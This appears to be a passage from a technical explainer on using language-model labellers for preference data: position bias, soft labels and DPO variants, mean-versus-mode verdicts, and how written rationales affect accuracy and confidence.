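Averaging the two probabilities always favours the response that the labeller would prefer without a position effect, however large that effect is. But it also moves the label towards 0.5. Here the shift is trivial, since the label is 0.66 and would be sigmoid(0.7) = 0.67 without a position effect. If the advantage of the first position were 4 instead of 0.5, A's probability would be 0.99 when it came first and 0.04 when it came second, for an average of 0.51. A heavily biased labeller therefore produces many labels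 that look like ties. Averaging the log-odds would avoid this, though a label near 0.5 may be sensible when swapping the order reverses the labeller's answer so completely.

The average alone cannot distinguish these cases from real ties. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 from the two runs give a label of 0.5, as do two probabilities of 0.5. In the first case the labeller has chosen by position, while in the second it may have found the summaries equally good. Storing both runs preserves this difference and lets the developer measure position bias on every dataset without extra runs.

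Swapping has no effect on biases that travel with the response. If the labeller favours longer summaries, the longer one gets the same bonus in both positions. Were A the longer summary, a length bonus of 0.7 in log-odds would account for the whole label of 0.66, and nothing in the two runs would reveal it. (In this prompt format the first summary is also always number 1, so the test cannot separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the digit "1". Averaging cancels both.)

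More recent measurements also show less position bias in the larger model. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions with human verdicts. Without written reasoning, swapping the responses changed GPT-4o's probabilities by an average of 0.09 on RewardBench and 0.13 on MT-Bench, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.33 and 0.36. These are average changes in probability, so they aren't comparable with Lee and colleagues' percentages of pairs.

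Low position bias on one dataset does not guarantee low bias on another. When Wang and colleagues used a third dataset, with its annotation guidelines as the prompt, they found severe position bias in both models. Both models date from 2024, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a frontier model of late 2026.

How the two runs are combined also affects accuracy. One method takes the most likely verdict from each run and calls the pair a tie if they conflict. The other averages the probabilities first and then takes the most likely verdict. On RewardBench, where the judge wrote out its reasoning and could also declare a tie, averaging first raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. A predicted tie counted as half right, so when the two runs conflicted, the stronger preference was evidently right more often than not. GPT-4o's verdicts seldom conflicted, and it gained only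 0.3 points.

Swapping becomes impractical when a labeller ranks many responses in one prompt, because seven responses can appear in 5,040 orders. GPT-4o tended to favour earlier responses in these rankings too. Of the prompts Wang and colleagues tried, asking directly for the final ranking gave the highest accuracy but also the most position bias.

### Soft labels and the reward model

The hard-label loss needs only a small change to accept soft labels. Write p for the label given to A, and d for the score gap r(A) − r(B). The soft cross-entropy loss is

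loss = −p × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) × log(1 − sigmoid(d))

If p is 1, the second term vanishes and the hard-label loss remains. The slope of the loss with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − p. The loss is therefore smallest where the reward model's probability equals the label:

sigmoid(d) = p, which gives d = ln(p / (1 − p))

For the label of 0.66, this is ln(0.66 / 0.34), which happens to be about 0.66 as well; a label of 0.9 gives a gap of 2.2. With the 0.66 label, training widens the gap if it is smaller than 0.66 and narrows it if it is larger.

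With a hard label, the loss has slope sigmoid(d) − 1 at a gap of d. This is always negative, so a larger gap always reduces the loss. The loss falls to 0.007 at a gap of 5 points and 0.00005 at 10 points, but it never reaches a minimum. In practice the gap stays finite because the reward model must fit thousands of other pairs with the same parameters and because training stops. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models for only two or three passes through the data.

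Soft labels also reduce the harm from mistakes the labeller is unsure about. In the kitten example, the reward model gave the better summary a probability of 0.88, so a wrong hard label produced a correction of 0.88. If the labeller had preferred the worse summary with a probability of only 0.55, the soft label for the better one would have been 0.45 and the correction 0.88 − 0.45 = 0.43, about half as large. A mistake made with a probability of 0.99 does almost as much harm as a wrong hard label. The benefit of soft labels therefore depends largely on how well the labeller's probabilities match how often it is right.

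Soft labels have a smaller advantage over hard labels than the formulas suggest if similar pairs recur in the dataset. If 100 people label one pair and 66 choose A, their hard labels add up to the same loss as one soft label of 0.66 counted 100 times. The loss pushes the two scores apart without limit when each pair has a single hard label. A reward model that sees many similar pairs can still learn from the mixture of labels that the choice is close, but it needs more data. This works only if the labels vary, and a labeller that gives A a probability of 0.66 on every similar pair would give them all the same hard label.

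In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared soft and hard labels from a labeller that wrote no reasoning. They report that soft labels led to "much better results", probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. They give no figures for this comparison, which appears in a passage on changes that seemed to help qualitatively. When the labeller reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so soft labels taken directly from a single rationale would have differed little from hard ones.

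### Training the policy directly on soft labels

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the gap d is a constant, β, times the amount by which training has raised the policy's log-odds of writing A instead of B. DPO with the soft cross-entropy loss is called conservative DPO. With the label of 0.66 and β at 0.1, it stops pushing the policy towards A once those log-odds have risen by 6.6. The ratio of A's probability to B's is then about 760 times its starting value. Small changes per token can produce a change this large, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

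*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different use of the label. It keeps the hard-label loss but multiplies the gap by 2p − 1:

loss = −log sigmoid((2p − 1) × d), where p is the label of the preferred response

The name comes from the derivation, which replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of the two responses' probabilities. The multiplier is 0 for a label of 0.5, so the pair has no effect on training. It is 0.32 for a label of 0.66 and 0.9 for a label of 0.95. The next table shows how strongly each method pushes the policy towards A when the label is 0.66. Negative values mean a push towards B.

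| Current gap d | DPO with a hard label | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.22 | 0.11 |

Conservative DPO and geometric averaging initially push the model towards A with equal strength. Conservative DPO uses the label as a target, so its push reverses once the gap between the responses is too large. Geometric averaging uses the label to weight the pair and keeps pushing towards A.

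To compare the methods, the researchers trained PaLM 2 XS on labels from PaLM 2 L, extracted with the softmax and averaged over both orders. They rounded the same probabilities to get the hard labels, so differences in the labeller could not affect the result. They then measured how often the trained policy's response beat one from PaLM 2 L.

| Task | DPO with hard labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
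|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans for everyday tasks | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Conservative DPO was clearly worse than hard labels on helpful dialogue and plans, and about equal on the other two tasks. The difference on plans was much larger against responses from GPT-4, where the win rates were 35.7% for conservative DPO, 66.2% for hard labels and 72.4% for geometric averaging. However, PaLM 2 L both supplied the labels and judged all these comparisons, so the win rates measure how well each policy learned that model's preferences. People might rank the methods differently.

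The researchers explain this result by arguing that predicting preferences and writing good responses are different goals. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy at predicting the labels on pairs from several sources, yet it often produced the worst text. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, each better than the last, most of the training data clustered around the 20th and 70th actions. Conservative DPO reproduced the data accurately, including the peak among the poor actions, while the other two methods moved towards the good actions. The policies in the tests always wrote their most likely response, so a policy would do badly if its highest peak was among poor responses.

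This result is not evidence against using soft labels to train a separate reward model. The label of 0.66 only sets the target gap between the reward model's two scores, and reinforcement learning can still move the policy as far towards the higher score as its penalty allows. In conservative DPO, the same label limits how far the policy itself moves. This difference could explain why soft labels worked well for Bai and colleagues but poorly in conservative DPO.

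The choice of loss matters less when the labeller nearly always gives one response a probability close to 1. On the original response pairs in the summary and dialogue datasets, most of PaLM 2 L's labels fell between 0.95 and 1. To get many labels between 0.7 and 0.9, the researchers had to pair preferred responses from the datasets with new ones from PaLM 2 L. Such pairs may become more common in practice, since two responses from a strong policy are often both good.

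### Weighted scores for single responses

Scoring each response alone removes position bias, because there is only one response in the prompt. For their scores from 1 to 10, Lee and colleagues defined the scale "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY" and ended the prompt with "SCORE:". They read the probability of each of the ten scores, divided by the total and took the weighted average:

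s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the labeller gives the first summary a 6 with probability 0.15, a 7 with 0.45 and an 8 with 0.40. For the second summary, the probabilities of the same scores are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The most likely score is 7 for both, so a developer who recorded only that token would see a tie. Weighting each score by its probability gives 7.25 for the first summary and 6.70 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Lee and colleagues rescaled weighted scores like these to run from −1 to 1 before using them as rewards.

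One way to turn the scores into a soft preference label is to calculate how likely each summary is to get the higher score when each score is drawn at random from its summary's distribution. The first summary scores higher with probability 0.54, the second with probability 0.135, and they tie with probability 0.325. Counting a tie as half a win gives the first summary a label of 0.54 + 0.1625 ≈ 0.70.

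Some models split the number 10 into the tokens "1" and "0", so on a scale from 1 to 10, the probability of "1" as the next token includes both the worst score and the best. The scale from 1 to 9 that Wang and colleagues used in most of their experiments avoids this problem.

### The mean against the most likely token

Wang and colleagues systematically tested whether using the full distribution leads to better verdicts. They compared the mode of the judge's answer distribution with its mean. The mode is the most likely token, which is what the model writes when it answers without random sampling. The mean is the average of all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

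Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which is specialised for evaluation. Each judge worked in three formats: scoring one response at a time, scoring two in the same prompt, and choosing the better of two. They ran every format with and without written reasoning, on four categories of RewardBench and on the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs where the human verdicts were unanimous. The mean was more accurate in 92 of the resulting 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 cases. Because the cases share judges and questions, they are much weaker evidence than 120 independent experiments would be, but some of the gains are large enough to be convincing.

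| Judge and format, without written reasoning | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one response | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one response | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o, choosing the better of two | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the better of two | 58.9% | 68.6% |

These are accuracies on RewardBench as a whole. In the rows for choosing between two responses, the mode takes a verdict from each order of the responses and records a tie if the verdicts conflict, while the mean averages the probabilities, as in the worked example. Using the mean instead of the mode added less than a point for GPT-4o.

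When the judge scores one response at a time, nearly all of the mean's gain over the mode comes from breaking ties. The mode gave both responses the same score on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. A tie counted as half right, so the mode's accuracy on those pairs was 50%, compared with 72% for the mean with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama-3.1-8B. Breaking the ties should therefore add about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, close to the actual gains of 4.0 and 7.1. The two methods were about equally accurate on the remaining pairs.

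When the researchers had GPT-4o score on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, the mode's share of ties rose to 20% and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. The model concentrates its probability on round numbers. In one test, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for the numbers next to them. The mean was more accurate than the mode, at 86.7%.

Using the mean can also reduce accuracy. When Prometheus-2-7B chose between two responses on MT-Bench without reasoning first, accuracy was 43.0% with the mode and 33.4% with the mean. Both are below chance, so this judge's probabilities tended to favour the wrong response, and breaking its ties with the mean added more wrong verdicts than right ones.

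Averaged probabilities also produce more consistent rankings. Wang and colleagues looked for sets of three responses in which A beats B, B beats or ties with C, but A does not beat C. A reward model cannot fit this pattern because it gives each response a single score. The pattern appeared in 21.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's triplets with a hard verdict from each order, and in 2.3% with averaged probabilities. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 2.2% to 0.3%. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties.

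The study tested only the verdicts and trained no policies on them. For hard labels, its results suggest that the choice between mean and mode matters little when a strong labeller compares pairs, but a great deal with a small labeller or with scores for single responses. Whether it is better to compare responses or score them separately also depends on the labeller. GPT-4o did best when it compared two responses, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% by scoring them one at a time and at most 76.8% with both in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a powerful judge benefits from seeing both responses. Scoring responses separately also avoids position bias, to which small models are most prone. However, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that coherence ratings shift most when the prompt is reworded, which is a reason to test such scores under more than one wording.

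## Written reasoning before the verdict

In the prompts described so far, the labeller gives its verdict in the first token it writes. It can instead write out short reasoning about the two responses before giving its verdict. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and researchers had already used it to improve language models' answers to arithmetic problems.

Lee and colleagues do this in two steps. First they replace the ending "Preferred Summary=" with a request to consider the criteria and explain which summary is better, followed by "Rationale:". The model writes up to 512 tokens, picking the most likely token each time (greedy decoding). Then they send the original prompt again with the rationale attached and the usual ending restored, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. Each pair needs two rationales, one for each order of the summaries.

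These rationales averaged 61 tokens, or a few sentences. At the GPT-4 prices in the researchers' cost estimate, both rationales together cost less than a cent per pair, about 13% of the total.

Without an exemplar, the prompt leaves the form of the rationale open. The exemplar about the birthday message sets a form by giving each summary a score and a sentence of justification on each of the four criteria before giving the answer. Bai and colleagues also wrote exemplars of reasoning by hand, and prompted the labeller with "Let's think step-by-step". For these labels they switched from a pretrained model to one already trained with RLHF to be helpful, because it typically wrote better rationales.

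### The argument for rationales

The argument rests on three claims:

- Comparing two responses takes several steps, such as checking each summary against the post and then weighing an omission against a mistake.
- Writing the steps out improves the verdict. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, and each token it writes becomes input for the next, so a rationale gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results.
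- The verdict follows from the written text, so that people can read the rationale to learn why the labeller chose a response.

These can fail separately. A rationale might improve the labels without accurately describing how the labeller chose them, and a labeller might reason at length about pairs that didn't need it.

### Modest gains in 2022 and 2023

Bai and colleagues tested labellers on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers had written the conversations themselves and decided which reply was better. Models could now score well over 90% on the 221 comparisons from earlier work, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, including cases where a harmless and helpful reply should rank above an evasive one. Written reasoning improved accuracy significantly for the larger models. The researchers expected from the trend that models above 52 billion parameters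 would compete with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

The policy trained on labels with rationales seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the policy trained on labels without them. The rationales may not be the cause, since the two sets of labels also came from different models.

Lee and colleagues' results with PaLM 2 Large are a cleaner comparison because only the prompt changed. Each cell gives labeller agreement first without a rationale, then with one.

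| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, zero-shot | 76.1% → 77.5% | 67.8% → 69.1% | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| Detailed, zero-shot | 77.4% → 78.0% | 67.6% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 70.1% |
| Detailed, one-shot | 76.2% → 77.4% | 67.6% → 67.4% | 71.5% → 69.9% |
| Detailed, two-shot | 76.3% → 76.8% | 67.3% → 67.4% | 71.6% → 69.2% |

On summaries, written reasoning raised agreement with all four prompts, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Each gain is small enough to be chance, and the gains aren't independent because the prompts were tested on the same pairs, but their consistency makes a small real benefit likely. On helpful dialogue, agreement rose noticeably only with the Base prompt. On harmless dialogue, adding a rationale to the prompt with two exemplars lowered agreement by 2.4 points, the largest change in the table.

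The conflict between "most harmful" and "preferred" in the harmlessness prompt might explain that loss. After writing several sentences about why one reply is safer, a labeller may well name it as the "preferred" one, which is the wrong answer under this prompt. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Lee and colleagues got their strongest result without written rationales. For training, they used labels from the best prompt for each task, which for harmless dialogue was the Base prompt with two exemplars and no rationale. This was the task where the policy trained on AI labels beat the one trained on human labels.

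### When rationales lower accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested every judge with and without having it write a brief explanation before its verdict. The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench with the explanation, then without it. All figures use the mean of the answer distribution instead of its most likely token.

| Judge | Scoring one response alone | Scoring both in one prompt | Choosing the better of two |
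|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% → 88.0% | 87.1% → 87.6% | 88.6% → 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% → 79.3% | 72.1% → 76.8% | 74.2% → 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% → 72.1% | 68.1% → 71.0% | 63.9% → 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% → 75.2% | 70.5% → 70.8% | 69.7% → 48.8% |

When the judges gave scores, they did better without writing an explanation in all eight cases here, and in 30 of 40 when the researchers counted each RewardBench category and MT-Bench separately. When the judges had to name the better response, the three small models did worse without an explanation, with Prometheus-2-7B falling from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o did better without one on RewardBench but slightly worse on MT-Bench (85.9% without, 87.3% with).

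The middle column helps explain why the small models needed it. There the judge writes a score for each response, and the higher score wins. Prometheus-2-7B reached 70.8% this way without any explanation, slightly above the 69.7% it reached by explaining and then choosing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two scores themselves serve as an intermediate step. The first claim therefore seems right for small models, since they do badly when they must compare two texts in a single token, but the steps they need may be as short as two numbers.

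Writing more before giving a ranking did not help GPT-4o with longer lists of responses either. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests subtle differences between responses, GPT-4o ordered 69.9% of pairs correctly when it ranked the responses directly and 62.4% when it first compared every pair in writing.

These results come from one prompt per setting, and the researchers did not try to improve the wording. A better-worded request for reasoning might have reduced label quality less.

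### How a rationale narrows the distribution

In most rationales, the model states which response is better. Once the prompt contains "Summary 1 is better", the model assigns nearly all the probability after "Preferred Summary=" to "1", even when the choice was close.

Suppose that, if the labeller wrote 100 rationales for the same pair at random, 75 would favour summary A and 25 would favour B. Each leads to a probability of 0.99 for the summary it favours. The average over all of them is

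0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.745

which is a sensible soft label for a fairly close pair. But any single rationale gives 0.99 or 0.01. The uncertainty was in which rationale the model would write, and reading the answer tokens after one rationale cannot recover it.

To measure this narrowing, Wang and colleagues took the standard deviation of the judge's answers, with the options placed on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. For two options the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of one option, so a value of 0.065 on a single pair would mean a probability of about 0.996 for the winner. GPT-4o was already close to certain on most pairs, and the explanation removed nearly all the remaining uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell by only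 about a third, from 0.318 to 0.215.

For scores, the narrowing removes the small differences that the mean depends on. When GPT-4o scored one response at a time, its average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the researchers' scale of 1 to 9. If a judge gives two responses a 7 with near certainty, their means are almost equal and give little indication of which is better.

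This loss of spread seems to account for most of the lost accuracy. When the four judges scored single responses, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points using the mean score, but by only 1.4 points using the most likely score. If the explanations had mainly made the judgments worse, the most likely score should have lost about as much accuracy as the mean.

Explanations also made severe position bias more common, which is consistent with the same mechanism. If the order of the responses makes the opening words of a rationale favour one of them, a slight preference becomes a confident verdict. Averaging the verdicts from the two orders then gives a label near 0.5, which may hide a mild but consistent preference.

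### Clamping the probabilities

Bai and colleagues encountered the narrowing in 2022, when policies trained on their near-certain labels learned to give more extreme responses. They responded by clamping the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20% to 80% improved results slightly and 40% to 60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. They judged the improvement by reading the policies' responses and report no scores for it.

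Under the soft cross-entropy loss, each label sets a target for the gap between the reward model's two scores. Clamping puts a ceiling on that target:

| Label for the winner | Target gap |
|---|---|
| 0.99, unclamped | 4.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |

Nearly every label started close to 0 or 1, so nearly every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6. The few labels that were already between 0.4 and 0.6 don't change. A pair where one reply is dangerous and the other is fine gets the same 0.6 as a pair of almost equal replies. In effect, these are hard labels again, with the two target values closer together.

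Targets closer to 0.5 limit the damage from wrong labels. In the kitten example, clamping a wrong label to 0.4 reduces its correction from 0.88 to 0.48. But a correct label clamped to 0.6 also pushes the gap down, with a correction of 0.28, because the reward model's probability of 0.88 is above the target.

Clamping also doesn't make the labels accurate probabilities. A label of 0.6 is accurate only if the labeller picks the correct reply on 60% of the pairs given that label. If the labeller is right on 90% of them, the label should be 0.9.

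Clamping may have helped more by changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than by accounting for the labeller's uncertainty. Bai and colleagues' reward model also learned helpfulness from human labels. If those labels stayed hard, clamping the AI labels shrank the score differences due to harmlessness but not those due to helpfulness. The policy would then have been rewarded less for scolding a user or adding another line of reassurance. Bai and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, and their results cannot separate it from the simpler one that the labels were overconfident.

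### Averaging over several rationales

A more direct remedy is to sample several rationales for each pair and average the resulting probabilities. This is a form of self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and its answers are combined. Averaging restores some of the uncertainty that is lost when using a single rationale.

Bai and colleagues averaged over five rationales on their 438 comparisons and found a small further gain in accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that averaging lowered accuracy on summaries. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, with 0 meaning greedy decoding.

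| Rationales per order | Temperature | Labeller agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

The table does not show that averaging is harmful, because the temperature changed along with the number of rationales. It has no result for a single rationale at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0, which might have done even worse. Using 4 rationales instead of 16 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points, so the steady fall in agreement as temperature rises looks like the effect of worse rationales. Lee and colleagues suspect the same, although they found no common pattern when they read the rationales.

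In the paper's example from the kitten pair, the rationale written at temperature 1 is that Summary 2 is better because it mentions the diagnosis of Giardia, but only Summary 1 does.

Neither study tested why the two groups got different results, so these explanations are conjecture. Bai and colleagues may have compared five sampled rationales with one sampled rationale, in which case averaging could only reduce the noise. Lee and colleagues compared their sampled rationales with a greedy one, which has no sampling noise, so averaging first had to make up for the lower quality of the samples. Bai and colleagues' handwritten exemplars may also have kept the sampled reasoning on track, while Lee and colleagues' prompt had no exemplars.

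Even under good conditions, averaging over several rationales improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. If five independent rationales each had an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time. But rationales for the same pair come from the same model and tend to share its mistakes. On pairs where most rationales reach the wrong verdict, sampling more of them makes that verdict more likely to win the vote.

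Labeller agreement is also a poor test of whether averaging achieves its purpose, because it ignores how confident each label is. Lee and colleagues' averaged labels could have been less accurate about which response was better and still have carried more information about which pairs were close.

### Judges trained to reason

PaLM 2 and the pretrained models of 2022 had no special training in reasoning. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, at first mostly on maths and programming problems with checkable answers. Several groups have applied the same training to judging.

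In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models at Meta as judges, using 22,000 pairs of responses built so that the better one was known. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response had a wrong answer. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, a model distorted the request, and its answer to the distorted version served as the worse response. The judges saw each pair in both orders and wrote their reasoning and a verdict each time. One of the rewards was 1 only if both verdicts were correct, which discourages position bias. Over training, the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the responses against it.

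The table gives accuracy on two sets of pairs. In one, the right verdict depends on a checkable answer, such as the solution to a maths or coding problem. The other uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots. Whitehouse and colleagues took the figures for DeepSeek's two 27-billion-parameter models from earlier publications.

| Judge | Checkable answers | Human preferences |
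|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B before training | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| J1, 70B | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| J1, 70B, 32 rationales | 73.7% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| J1, 8B | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| J1, 8B, 32 rationales | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, written reasoning | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 rationales | 63.2% | 67.2% |
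| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, no written reasoning | 66.7% | 68.3% |

The 70B judge gained 7.2 points on checkable answers but only 0.4 on human preferences, and the smaller gain is within the margin of error for about 10,000 pairs. The small judge improved on both. Sampling 32 rationales added 0.3 to 2.7 points for J1 but required 32 times as much writing.

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek's two models, which are the same size and learned from the same number of preference pairs. One writes an assessment, while the other outputs a score directly. The model that outputs a score directly was more accurate on both sets, and slightly more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 on human preferences. The models date from 2025 and their training also differed in other ways, but long reasoning was clearly not necessary for predicting what people prefer.

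J1's training data may partly explain the uneven gains. A response to a distorted request is worse because it answers the wrong question, which a careful reader can verify, but there is no similar error to check for when two good answers differ in tone or emphasis.

In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (September 2026), Hong, Yu and colleagues trace the problem to the training method. A verdict depends on which criteria a judge picks and how carefully it applies them. With a maths problem, the criterion is obviously correctness, so the judge can only go wrong in applying it. With a chat reply or a story, the judge can also go wrong by picking the wrong criteria, even if it applies them flawlessly. Reinforcement learning on verdicts gives the whole rationale one reward, so it cannot single out the few words in which the judge chose its criteria.

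Their alternative uses a human annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of each preference. The same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the explanation. As the student writes its rationale, training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. In one story-writing example, the student gave a probability of 0.83 to naming "Originality" as the next criterion. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher shifted probability to words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". The researchers got the best results by training on only 30% of the tokens, leaving out those where the explanation most increased the teacher's certainty.

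| Category, 30B judge | Reinforcement learning on verdicts | Learning from explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Factuality | 71.8% | 79.2% |
| Focus on the request | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Maths (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4% | 88.4% |

Part of the advantage surely comes from the explanations, which give this judge information that the other judge never received. But that supports the researchers' diagnosis more than it undermines it, because people's reasons for preferring a response contain information that the judge does not find by reasoning longer. In the same tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, another judge trained to reason, averaged 76.9% over the two benchmarks, against 82.5% for the 30-billion-parameter judge trained on explanations.

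### When longer reasoning is worth its cost

The clearest way to test the effect of reasoning is to compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks of response pairs. Reasoning helped most on maths and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge, where it sometimes lowered accuracy.

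When Zhang and colleagues read individual cases, they found that reasoning improved the verdict when the judge had to verify intermediate steps, and was redundant when the better response was obvious. It made the verdict worse when the judge widened the question to include irrelevant considerations. So the claim that comparison takes several steps is true only for some pairs.

This agrees with Wang and colleagues' results for the same kind of judging. On RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of maths and coding pairs, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better of two responses 78.3% of the time when it wrote an explanation first and 64.6% of the time when it didn't. When it scored single responses, writing an explanation first reduced its accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2%. So even on maths and code, the benefit of an explanation depended on how the researchers asked for and read the verdict.

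*OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer. More thinking improved the weakest judges by a few points and the best judges by almost nothing. GPT-5.5 improved only slightly at higher thinking settings. Running the same judge again changed 6 to 9% of the labels but left overall accuracy about the same, so a single reasoned verdict on a close case still depends partly on chance.

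Size is only part of the explanation. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs with about 2,400 reasoning tokens each and again with about 10,400. It matched the reference decision on 84.0% of proofs both times, because the ten decisions that changed cancelled out. The total cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. By contrast, the agreement of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% to 84% between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The researchers conclude that developers have to test the reasoning setting on each model.

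The effect of reasoning also depends on the subject. On *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark of legal answers, reasoning usually improved accuracy, and the language the model reasoned in made no consistent difference. Legal answers resemble maths more than casual conversation because they contain claims that a judge model can check against rules and facts.

For a dataset with many kinds of prompts, Zhang and colleagues propose a router, a small model that selects whether to turn on reasoning for each pair. It is trained to maximise the share of correct verdicts while keeping the average number of tokens under a limit. To prepare it for prompts unlike those in training, they give pairs where the chosen mode led to a wrong verdict e^(1/τ) times as much weight as pairs where it led to a correct one. The setting τ is adjustable, and at τ = 1 the ratio is about 2.7. When the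 test data differed from the training data, the router achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and token use than ordinary routers. The possible gain shrinks as the judge gets larger, because large judges already do well without reasoning.

### Whether the stated reasons decided the verdict

The answer token nearly always matches the winner named in the rationale, but this match doesn't show whether that winner follows from the reasons given.

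Some of the rationales that Lee and colleagues print give the verdict before the reasons. One begins "Summary 2 is better" and then gives reasons, including the false one that Summary 1 describes the writer's girlfriend as a college graduate. A model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after the verdict cannot have affected it, and such a rationale adds little computation before the decision. The form with scores for each criterion avoids this by putting the verdict last. With that form, the rationale added 1.2 points on summaries, compared with 0.6 for the free form, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

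Reasoning written before a verdict does not necessarily affect it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured which steps of a written solution affect the final answer. They cut a model's solution to a maths problem after each step, let the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached the same answer. A jump in the count after a step meant that the step had affected the answer. In one geometry problem, two sentences of self-checking looked almost alike, but one left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the other, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

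Other language models were poor at finding these steps by reading the text. Training a model to find them helped a lot when the solution ended in a wrong answer, but much less when the answer was right. People who audit labels by reading rationales face the same difficulty and usually have only the text.

Du and colleagues also found that 61% of a small model's solutions were likely to succeed from the first step onwards with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved the problem before its response begins. That seems too strong, because the model still wrote out the rest of its reasoning in each of the 50 continuations. A high success rate from the start could equally mean that this reasoning reliably works.

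The study tested maths solutions, and a rationale about two summaries may behave differently, but its method is easy to apply to labelling. Using log-probabilities also takes less compute. A developer can append "Preferred Summary=" before the first sentence of the rationale and after each one, and read the probabilities of the two summaries each time. If the labeller gives Summary 1 a probability of 0.95 before it has written anything and 0.99 at the end, the rationale barely affected the label. If the winner changes halfway through, the developer can check the sentence where it changed against the post. The rationale can alter labeller agreement only on pairs whose winner changes, so comparing just those pairs with human labels would directly measure whether the rationale helped.

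## Whether the labeller's stated confidence can be trusted

How much soft labels help depends on whether the labeller's probabilities can be trusted, and that depends on what those probabilities are supposed to mean.

### Two meanings of 0.7

If a labeller gives one of two responses a probability of 0.7, this could mean 70% confidence in a fact, such as which response has the right answer, or an estimate that 70% of people would prefer that response.

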